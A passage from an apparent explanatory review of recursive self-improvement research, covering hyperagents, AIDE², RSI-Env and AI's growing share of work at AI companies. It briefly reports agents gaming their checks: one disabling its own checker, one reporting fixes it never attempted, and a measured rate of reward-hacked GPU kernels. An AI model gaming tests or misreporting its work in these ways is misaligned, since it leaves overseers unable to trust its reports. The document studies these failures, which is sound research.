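Finally, they tried Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B-A3B, a larger model that specialises in coding, on SWE-bench Verified. The MGM raised its score from 33.3% to 41.7%, still far below the 78.3% reached with the smaller Qwen3.6. Since Qwen3.6 is better at general reasoning, Liu and colleagues suggest that diagnosing a failure takes more than coding skill. This would be another reason to doubt that coding scores measure the ability to self-modify. But most of the gap between the two scores existed before any self-modification. The MGM gained five tasks with the coding model and six with Qwen3.6, too small a difference to show that either model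 was better at improving its agent.

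## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on better coding skill making an agent better at editing its own code, but few other skills help in this way. For example, a system that predicts which research papers a conference will accept needs one program to judge papers and another to rewrite the judging program. Making the judging program more accurate doesn't make the other program better at rewriting it.

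The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also can't change its diagnosis step, which follows a prompt that people wrote for coding. A designer could add a program to improve this step, but that program would then be fixed, and improving it would take another program. In work done at Meta and released in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by making the improving program part of the program it improves. They call the combined program a hyperagent and their system DGM-Hyperagents.

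### One program that can edit all of itself

A hyperagent is a Python program that contains a task agent, which solves the assigned tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. The meta agent may edit any file in the program, including its own code.

Both agents start out simple. The task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. The meta agent receives a one-sentence instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left. Its tools are a command line and a file editor that can already replace a chosen piece of text, an ability the Darwin Gödel Machine had to discover.

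The search works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the parent's meta agent decides what to change, and the system tests only the new version's task agent. The rule for choosing parents compares each score with the average of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50%, so the standard rises as the archive improves.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls it makes. It can't change the model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the time limit for each round. It also can't change the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment.

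### Results on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of work. The first was coding, with the Polyglot exercises. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and answers "accept" or "reject", and its score is the share of answers that match the conference's decisions. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that measures how well a robot is doing, and a learning algorithm uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a different reward function to get the robot's torso as high as possible. The researchers reserved the fourth kind, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, for a later experiment.

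Each run covered paper review and robot reward design together for 100 rounds and used about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Claude 4.5 Sonnet modified the agents and wrote the reward functions, while GPT-4o judged the papers. The researchers ran each method five times and scored the best agent from each run on tasks the search hadn't used. The table shows the medians, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

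| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
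| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine was bound to do badly here, because its diagnosis prompt is about improving the agent's coding and presents the failed task as a GitHub issue. For the customized version, the researchers rewrote this prompt to cover the task agent and the new kinds of task, and the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents' medians are higher, but neither difference is statistically significant. With five runs per method, the test can reach significance only if one method outscores the other in nearly every pairing, so it could easily miss a real difference. The results do show that hyperagents don't need the rewritten prompt.

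In the robot test, a robot rewarded only for its height learns to stand as tall as possible, which scores 0.348. To score higher, it has to jump, which requires crouching first, so the reward function has to encourage a movement that lowers the torso. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always led to jumping, while those of the customized Darwin Gödel Machine often led to standing still.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' median score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 over 80 rounds (18.3 percentage points). With the same models and number of rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 0.142 to 0.307 (16.5 points). Making the improvement procedure editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, where getting better at the task already helps with self-modification.

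### Starting from zero

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the agents improved at judging papers. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because GPT-4o can't tell which papers are good. An early edit in the best agent's history added an instruction to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject". Once the scoring program can read the answers, guessing gets about half of them right. For example, one agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time.

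The other 20 points or so came from matching the conferences' decisions more often. In round 39, the meta agent told the model to be a rigorous and critical reviewer, which proved unreliable. In round 54, it wrote that models need "structured processes, not attitude instructions", and had the task agent check each paper against a list of common weaknesses and then apply a decision rule. Some of the gain could also come from a better match to the overall acceptance rate, or from GPT-4o having memorized decisions that were already public. The researchers didn't control for either.

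The format problem also makes the ablations harder to interpret. When the initial meta agent made every modification, the median paper-review score stayed at 0.0, so in at least three of the five runs the final agent didn't get a single test paper right. This shows that the initial meta agent was poor at fixing the format, but gives little evidence about whether it could have improved a working reviewer.

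The robot task is a better guide because the first agent occasionally wrote a reward function that worked. With the fixed meta agent, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.213, about half of the full system's gain. But the format problem may have affected this result too. An agent had to pass a short preliminary test in both domains to get a full evaluation in either, so one that wrote good reward functions could miss a full evaluation because its paper reviews were unreadable.

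### Measuring the improver

To find out whether the meta agents themselves had improved, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k. They take a meta agent, give it a starting task agent A, and let it produce up to k new task agents by modifying A and its descendants. The meta agent itself stays the same throughout. Then:

improvement@k = score of the best new agent − score of A

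They use validation tasks to choose the best new agent, then score both it and A on separate test tasks. Suppose A scores 0.10 on the test and the meta agent writes 50 new versions. If the version with the best validation score gets 0.45 on the test, improvement@50 is 0.35. The meta agent can't change along the way, so the result depends on how good it was at the start.

The measure treats a rise from 0 to 0.1 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, though the second is usually harder. It also counts rounds rather than compute, so a meta agent that has learned to make many model calls per round may score higher partly because it uses more compute. Finally, it measures how well a meta agent improves task agents, but recursion also requires the meta agent to be good at improving meta agents.

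### Moving a meta agent to mathematics grading

The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests measured how well a finished coding agent worked with other models and benchmarks. *FreeEvolve* (2026) distinguishes these tests, which transfer the product of improvement, from tests that transfer the improvement procedure. STOP's improver had passed the second kind of test on small programming puzzles. Zhang and colleagues tried transferring the procedure between very different kinds of work. They took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot reward design and had them improve a grader of mathematics solutions.

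The grader receives an olympiad problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its own score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it most and in the fewest generations. They measured how much higher each descendant scored than the agent, and counted each generation's gains 60% as much as those of the one before. A 10-point gain therefore counted as 6 points for a child and 3.6 for a grandchild. The agent's rating was the average of these reduced gains over all its descendants.

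To see which half of a hyperagent mattered, they separated the edits that had produced it into changes to the task agent and changes to the meta agent. They could then transfer either half and reset the other to its original state. Each combination had 50 rounds to improve the grader, and the researchers ran it five times. The table shows improvement@50:

| Transferred part | Lowest run | Median | Highest run |
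|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.0 | 0.100 | 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55 | 0.620 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.630 | 0.63 |

The transferred meta agents succeeded every time, scoring at least 0.54, while the initial meta agent scored at most 0.13 when it started from the initial task agent. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, although in one run the transferred task agent was enough to reach 0.56. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement@50 of 0.0 on the same task.

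These results are stronger evidence than STOP's that a program became better at improving programs. They held for meta agents from five separate runs, while STOP's comparison used a single improver chosen for its good results.

However, the hyperagents were compared with a very weak improver. The initial meta agent's instruction doesn't mention raising the score or finding out why an agent failed. The graders started with a format problem much like the paper reviewers', and in most runs the initial meta agent couldn't fix it in 50 attempts. Among other changes to their own prompts, the hyperagents added that the goal is to find weaknesses by studying the code and the test results, which a person could have written in a minute. The experiment has no control with such a prompt, so it's unclear how much of the 0.620 came from this kind of basic instruction and how much from more elaborate changes.

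But fixing the format can't account for the whole gain. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly right, an agent that gave every solution 7 points would score about 0.35, so reaching 0.62 took some skill at telling good solutions from bad ones.

### What the meta agents had built

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools that the meta agents had written for themselves:

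- **Performance tracking.** The program records every version's score and compares the average of the last five with the average of the five before. A positive difference means that recent versions are better.
- **Persistent memory.** The meta agent keeps dated notes for later rounds. One set of notes records that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but rejected too many good papers. Version 64 was more balanced, at 61%. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers and dropped to 52%, which the meta agent put down to an overcorrection in the previous edit. It planned to combine the strengths of versions 55 and 64.
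- **Bias detection.** The program gives a warning when nearly all of the task agent's answers are the same. After it flagged the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.
- **Planning by rounds left.** With more than five rounds remaining, the meta agent's prompt suggests fundamental changes. In the last two, it recommends only bug fixes and cautious adjustments.

The meta agents built these tools without being asked, although the researchers had given them the test results and the number of remaining rounds. The tools also make changes to the meta agent more recursive than a better file editor would, since a record of which edits worked can inform every later edit, whatever the task.

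The evidence that the tools caused the transfer comes from reading the code. The researchers didn't remove the memory or the tracker from a transferred meta agent to see whether its improvement@50 fell. Some of this code may have little effect, like the HGM agent's function that reported fixes it had never attempted.

### Whether the gains compound

If self-improvement compounds, a hyperagent with a good meta agent should increasingly outperform one that starts from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 rounds of mathematics grading, during which the meta agents could keep modifying themselves. Hyperagents transferred from the earlier runs reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for those that began with the initial agent. The difference isn't statistically significant.

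The hyperagents that started from scratch had therefore almost caught up. Transfer gave the others a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that they would end up with better graders. In the previous experiment, with the meta agent fixed, the transferred hyperagents had reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. With self-modification allowed, they reached only 0.640 after 200 rounds.

One explanation is that little room for improvement was left. ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scores 0.670 on the same test, and further gains get harder as scores rise. The researchers also had a transferred meta agent improve ProofAutoGrader, and after 200 rounds the best version scored 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new version recognized 43 almost correct solutions instead of 13, but it also marked down more solutions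 that were fully correct. ProofAutoGrader's score differs by 11 points between the 100 test tasks and the whole benchmark, so a three-point difference on the test tasks is weak evidence that one grader is better.

In the side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked agents at random. In every run, they replaced it within a few rounds with a version of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for agents with few children. The average score on paper review and robot reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule written by the researchers. None of these differences is significant, and there is no sign that the hyperagents found a better way to search than people had.

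Zhang and colleagues say that self-improvement could accelerate, but they do not claim to have observed this. They report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that this may be because the tasks and scoring are fixed, and that a system might keep improving for longer if its tasks became harder as it got better.

### Runs by another team

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, ran the published hyperagent code with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, making the modifications. In five runs of 40 rounds on Polyglot, the median gain on 166 new tasks was 5.42 percentage points (nine tasks), from a starting score of 16.27%. The gain in the original experiment was 18.3 points, but that experiment had twice as many rounds and a different starting agent. In a typical run, only 5% of the new agents qualified for a full evaluation by solving at least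 four of the first ten tasks.

Xie and colleagues then added a fixed step that made the meta agent review each draft once for likely failures. This raised the share of agents that qualified from 5% to 35%, though it used almost three times as many tokens. The meta agents could have written such a step into their own code, but either they didn't or their versions worked much less well than the researchers' version.

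The team's own system adds a program that predicts, before any testing, which tasks an edit will fix or break. If the edit looks likely to lower the score, the meta agent can revise it. The median gain on the new coding tasks rose to 13.25 points. However, this method uses more tokens per round, which accounts for much of its advantage. Averaged over the whole run, its best score so far was 46% higher than that of ordinary hyperagents with the same number of rounds, but only 10.9% higher with the same number of tokens.

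The prediction program also learns from its mistakes, so Xie and colleagues used it for another test of transfer. They took a program that had developed on paper review and robot reward design and used it to develop mathematics graders. On 100 new tasks, these graders were 4 percentage points more accurate than those developed with a fresh prediction program. This benefit was much smaller than the benefit of transferring a trained meta agent. The two tools differ, but this time the untrained version could already do its job.

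## AIDE² and RSI-Env: agents that improve AI research and model training

The systems described so far mostly rewrote agents that fix bugs, review papers or grade mathematics. Getting better at these jobs doesn't directly produce better AI. In July 2026, the company Weco AI announced AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. RSI-Env, from November 2026, also lets an agent retrain its own model.

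*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Weco's September paper on AIDE², gives an economic reason for working on research agents. Advances in a field tend to take more and more effort, which a research process that keeps getting more efficient could offset.

### How AIDE² works

AIDE² has an inner agent and an outer agent. The inner agent receives a program and a way to score it, such as a script that trains a model and the model's accuracy. It writes a new version of the program, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. Then it submits one version.

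The outer agent does the same kind of work on the inner agent's own code. It reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. A rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x_t)

Here a is the inner agent, T is the number of tasks, x_t is the program that the agent submits for task t, and r_priv is that program's score on hidden data. While working, the agent sees only a public score based on other data, so a program that merely fits the public data will get a poor hidden score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current best agent on the public scores but not on the hidden ones. A system without hidden scores might have accepted them.

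The grading tasks cover training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The inner agent started as AIDE₀, a simplified version of Weco's research agent AIDE, and ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model. The outer agent was Weco's production version of AIDE, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

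The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run. The paper's formula for a rewrite makes this visible:

a_k = a_out(a_<k, g(a_<k))

Only the inner agent a has a step number k, because the outer agent a_out stays fixed, like the learning procedure I in Yin and colleagues' formula for a fixed improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next step edits. But the rewritten agent never does the editing in the main run, so that run is repeated optimization by a fixed program. They tried an improved agent in the outer role only in a separate experiment.

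### The four requirements

Srikanth and colleagues set four requirements for their evidence:

1. A single run has to produce several improvements, since one could be luck.
2. Every version of the agent gets the same budget, so it can't win by spending more.
3. The improvements have to help on tasks that played no part in selecting them.
4. The final agent has to hold up against a strong agent built by people.

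Several of the earlier experiments failed at least one of these four conditions. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score came from tasks that the system had also used to rank its agents. But a fixed improver could meet all four conditions, because none of them requires the agent to get better at improving agents.

### Eight days against two years

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by only about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by chance. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

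They then tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 of the main run on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses the code of real research projects. For WeatherBench 2, the agent had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for grading. The table shows averages with standard errors, and higher averages are better throughout.

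| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents clearly improved on AIDE₀, so the gains extend beyond the tasks used to grade them. AIDE₈₅ had a large lead over the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. The human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀ there, so two years of human development had apparently brought no advantage on this kind of problem. On FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent were level, and on MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s lead was about as large as the uncertainty.

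The WeatherBench 2 result comes from one task, which each agent tried three times. The evolved agents found nearly the same change to the weather model every time. The other two agents found something comparable at most once, so the evolved agents' advantage was that they found the solution reliably.

Comparing eight days with two years also overstates the loop's speed advantage. The outer agent was a product of those two years, and it ran on a model from April 2026 that Weco's engineers didn't have for most of that time. The engineers also had to build something that works in a product, while Srikanth and colleagues say the evolved agents are complex and hard to interpret, may contain unused code, and could be difficult to deploy.

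### What the rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always worked on its best program so far, so nearly all its attempts could descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ gives each draft one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and later versions of the program inherit it. To pick the next strategy, it mostly uses a standard formula called UCB1, which adds a bonus to a strategy's average score:

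average score + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of tries and n is the number for that strategy. Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 20 tries and another 0.60 over 5. Their totals are 1.27 and 1.73, so the agent tries the second, which it knows less about. It then improves the best program that uses that strategy. Every five steps, it also takes the best program overall and develops it further with a different strategy, which helps when the leading approach has stopped improving.

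The other large change was to the prompts. AIDE₀'s prompts contained every earlier program and its output, so they kept growing. AIDE₈₅ used a short summary instead, and added up to three recurring error messages when at least 15% of its programs had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench.

Since the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts, which could explain much of the gain on those two benchmarks. Extra attempts can't explain the gain on FML-Bench, where the limit was 100 steps regardless of cost. However, five of AIDE₀'s 54 runs there ended early because the prompt had become too long for the model.

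Some of the new code has no effect. One rule is meant to stop the agent from submitting a program that got a high score by luck. It subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score, but the penalty never changes the candidates' ranking, so it never affects which program the agent submits.

AIDE₈₅ also contains a repair to one of the grading tasks. If a single test case failed, that task's hidden scoring script crashed on all of them, and the new code prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair means that code written by the loop could affect the hidden scoring, and some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

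The evolved scaffold also helped other models, though not in every case. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀ scored 1796. Fable 5 costs more per call, so the same money buys fewer attempts. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### Objective hacking on GPU kernels

Selecting agents by their scores can favour those that game the test. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, disabled its own checker. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper, calls such gaming a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimize code. Srikanth and colleagues looked for it in a kind of work that the grading tasks didn't include.

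A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a computation on a graphics chip. In this test, the agent rewrites a kernel to make it faster and sees only how fast the kernel runs by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the new kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as hacked if it was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, lost over half of that speedup or crashed.

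| Agent | Share of hacked kernels | Cases, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

These figures differ from those in the July announcement. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's summary of that announcement, reports that the rate fell from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for the human-built agent. Both sets of figures point in the same direction, but the paper's gap between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent is only three cases.

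The measure doesn't show whether an agent was trying to cheat, since a kernel written in good faith may also work well by itself and badly in training. An agent that rarely made kernels faster would also get a low rate, and the paper doesn't report the speedups.

If the decline is real, its cause is unclear. Noqta credits three defences that the loop built, but one of them is the rule that never changed a choice. Another, which may well have helped, is a reminder in the prompt that hidden data will determine the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions.

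### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. They compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent in the outer role. Each started with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps.

The runs with AIDE₄₇ in charge reached an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-built agent reached 0.782. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. Both averages are close to the 0.778 reached at the end of the main run. If the grading tasks leave little room above that level, even a much better improver would have had trouble scoring much higher.

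Judging from three runs, AIDE₄₇ was therefore about as good an improver as the agent that produced it. It's unclear how much of that ability came from the loop, because nobody tried AIDE₀ in the outer role. AIDE₀ has largely the same design as the human-built agent, so it might have done just as well.

Weco had published a scale of recursive self-improvement in July, which iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, another company's web page, reproduces:

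| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegation | The system improves itself, but more slowly than people would |
| 1 | Net positive | It improves itself more efficiently than people improving it by hand |
| 2 | Ignition | It also becomes better at improving itself |
| 3 | Inflection | Its gains grow even though the effort stays fixed |

In July, Weco claimed Level 1 for AIDE² and said it was not near an intelligence explosion. The September paper doesn't claim a numbered level. Weco put the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and hyperagents at Level 0. But Zhang and colleagues showed that hyperagents' evolved meta agents were far better improvers than the weak one they started with, which is close to what Level 2 describes. A single scale hides the fact that AIDE² has a stronger comparison with human work than hyperagents but weaker evidence of recursion.

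### RSI-Env: continuing as the updated system

In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the agent that changes itself also carries out the next round, and the changes can include its model's weights. The agent started as Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, in a minimal scaffold with two tools: a command line and a way to summarise a long history.

A run has up to ten rounds of three hours each. In each round, the agent reads its notes from earlier rounds, tests ideas in a sandbox and may submit a new scaffold, new weights or both. A separate program called the Host Controller, which the agent can't edit, checks that the new version works. That version then replaces the old one and begins the next round.

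To change its weights, the agent writes a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired response. It chooses the training settings and sends everything to a training service, which adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely and returns a new model. The agent can also design its own reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from rewards. Salvaggio's objection that the same network writes the code in every round no longer applies once the agent has retrained its model. The agent still can't build a foundation model from scratch.

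Models had trained on their own output before RSI-Env. As Qu and colleagues describe, STaR (2022) trained a model on its own explanations when they had led to correct answers, and SEAL (2025) let a model write its own training data and choose the training settings. Co-Harness (2026) alternated between changing the scaffold and training the model. In RSI-Env, the updated scaffold and model also take over the research together.

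The Host Controller accepts any version that runs, even if it is worse. In most of the experiments, the researchers don't tell the agent which benchmarks they will use, so it has to write its own tests to check whether a change helped.

### From 82% to 88% on SimpleQA

In one run, the agent's goal was to use knowledge more accurately. Qu and colleagues measured this with 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The original system answered 82.0% correctly. It rewrote its scaffold, which raised the score to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%.

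Each step corresponds to 15 more correct answers. Forty-eight examples are too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the training probably changed the agent's way of answering more than its knowledge.

The updated system continued the work, but the sequence doesn't show that the first update made it better at the work. The original system might have written equally good training examples. The researchers could have tested this by having the original system also attempt the second step and comparing the results. The run also contains only two accepted updates, with equal gains, so it provides little evidence about whether such gains would shrink or grow.

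The same run made the agent worse at other tasks. The table shows the final scores from this run and three others in which the agent improved itself. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions. AIME contains competition mathematics problems, and Terminal-Bench contains practical command-line tasks.

| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
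| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Any improvement | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Using tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

The knowledge run lost 12.2 points on GPQA Diamond and more than half its score on Terminal-Bench. Training may have caused these losses, since new weights affect everything a model does, but the open-goal run changed only its scaffold and still lost 4.8 points on SimpleQA.

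The gains don't always match the goals either. The agent's mathematics improved most when its goal was to use tools better, and not at all when its goal was to reason better. AIME, the mathematics test, has only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of this.

The scores may also be noisier than they look. Qu and colleagues describe all but the Terminal-Bench scores as averages of three trials. But every AIME score in the paper equals a whole number of correct answers out of 30, and the GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA scores also match whole numbers of correct answers. Averages of three trials would almost never do this so consistently, so these scores may come from single trials.

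The agent didn't reliably do better when it knew the benchmark. In another run, its goal was to improve its SimpleQA score, which it could ask for, but the score fell from 82.0% to 65.6%. AIDE² would have kept the original version, because it accepts a rewrite only if the grade rises.

### Stronger outside improvers

Qu and colleagues repeated the experiments with two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improving the Qwen agent. The two stronger models stayed unchanged throughout. The table shows the results on the benchmarks that matched each goal.

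| Goal and benchmark | Start | Agent itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement, GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 73.2% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Any improvement, AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| Reasoning, GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning, AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Using tools, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
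| Knowledge, SimpleQA | 82.0% | 88.0% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

The stronger models did not reliably do better and often made the agent worse. When the agent could see its benchmark scores, it did best by itself on Terminal-Bench, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on AIME and both outside models did better on SimpleQA.

These results don't show that a small model is as good at AI research as a large one. In the runs in the table, the agent used 25 to 29 of its 30 hours, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after four to seven and GPT-5.6 Sol after just over one. In the run with an open goal, GPT-5.6 Sol made ten changes to the scaffold in 76 minutes, and the AIME score fell by 16.6 points. Neither outside model's final version included retrained weights. Each combination was run only once, so chance may also have decided some comparisons. A fairer test would make the outside models use the full time and keep only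 the changes that helped.

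## Self-improvement inside AI companies

The agent in RSI-Env could retrain a small model but couldn't build a new one. At AI companies, researchers increasingly use the current model to help build the next one. This is by far the largest loop in which AI improves AI.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of choosing training data. AI agents write the code, start the experiment, fix what breaks and summarise the results. The researcher decides whether the idea worked and whether to use it in the next model. Some months later, that model replaces the old one and may do the same work faster or take on harder work.

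In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a frozen model edits the scaffold around it. In a company, the model itself changes, so the gains can exceed what a better scaffold gets from the same model. But no single program does the rewriting. People choose the goals, judge the results and pay for the computers, so the improver is the whole company, including the AI.

This makes the AI's contribution hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues could rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed modifier and compare the results, but no company can repeat a year of its research without AI, and its staff and computing power grow in the meantime.

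Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. By this definition, Anthropic says, it hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. The essay describes how work at the company has changed. People first wrote all the code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then used agents that edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The essay gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing as making this stage the core of its business plan.

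### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic has published several figures about Claude's part in its work:

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Code per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 |
| Over 90% | September 2026 | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote |
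| Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of research and development work that Claude led |

The first two come from the June essay. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase, so discarded drafts don't count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

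The next two figures come from the October securities filing, according to the news outlet Infobae. The multiples of 8 and 45, reported one quarter apart, have different baselines and may not count code in the same way, so comparing them may overstate the growth. All four figures measure how much code was produced, not how useful it was.

The 26% figure is more relevant because it covers research as well as programming. Anthropic published it in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company had its own models rate who had led each piece of work, and Claude was still under human supervision when it led. The same method gave less than 1% for February. The ratings may overstate Claude's share, but if the error stayed about the same, the rise is real. The share of work Claude led doesn't measure how much time it saved, since a project it led might have taken a person an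 afternoon.

Surveying staff has problems too. In March 2026, the median employee in an Anthropic survey reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's own experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

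### Why writing most of the code doesn't multiply the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. The other 60 go to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of s, the whole project goes faster by:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/s)

| Speed of coding | Hours of coding | Total hours | Overall speed-up |
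|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Ten times as fast | 4 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Instant and free | 0 | 60 | 1.67 |

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would go at most 1.67 times as fast. The share of code written by AI doesn't determine s. If Claude writes 90% of the code but engineers spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, s is 1 and the project goes no faster.

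The ceiling assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in his own name, points out that they don't have to. When code becomes cheap, a researcher can run five experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. He uses a standard economic formula in which extra code can partly replace other work:

U = M^β

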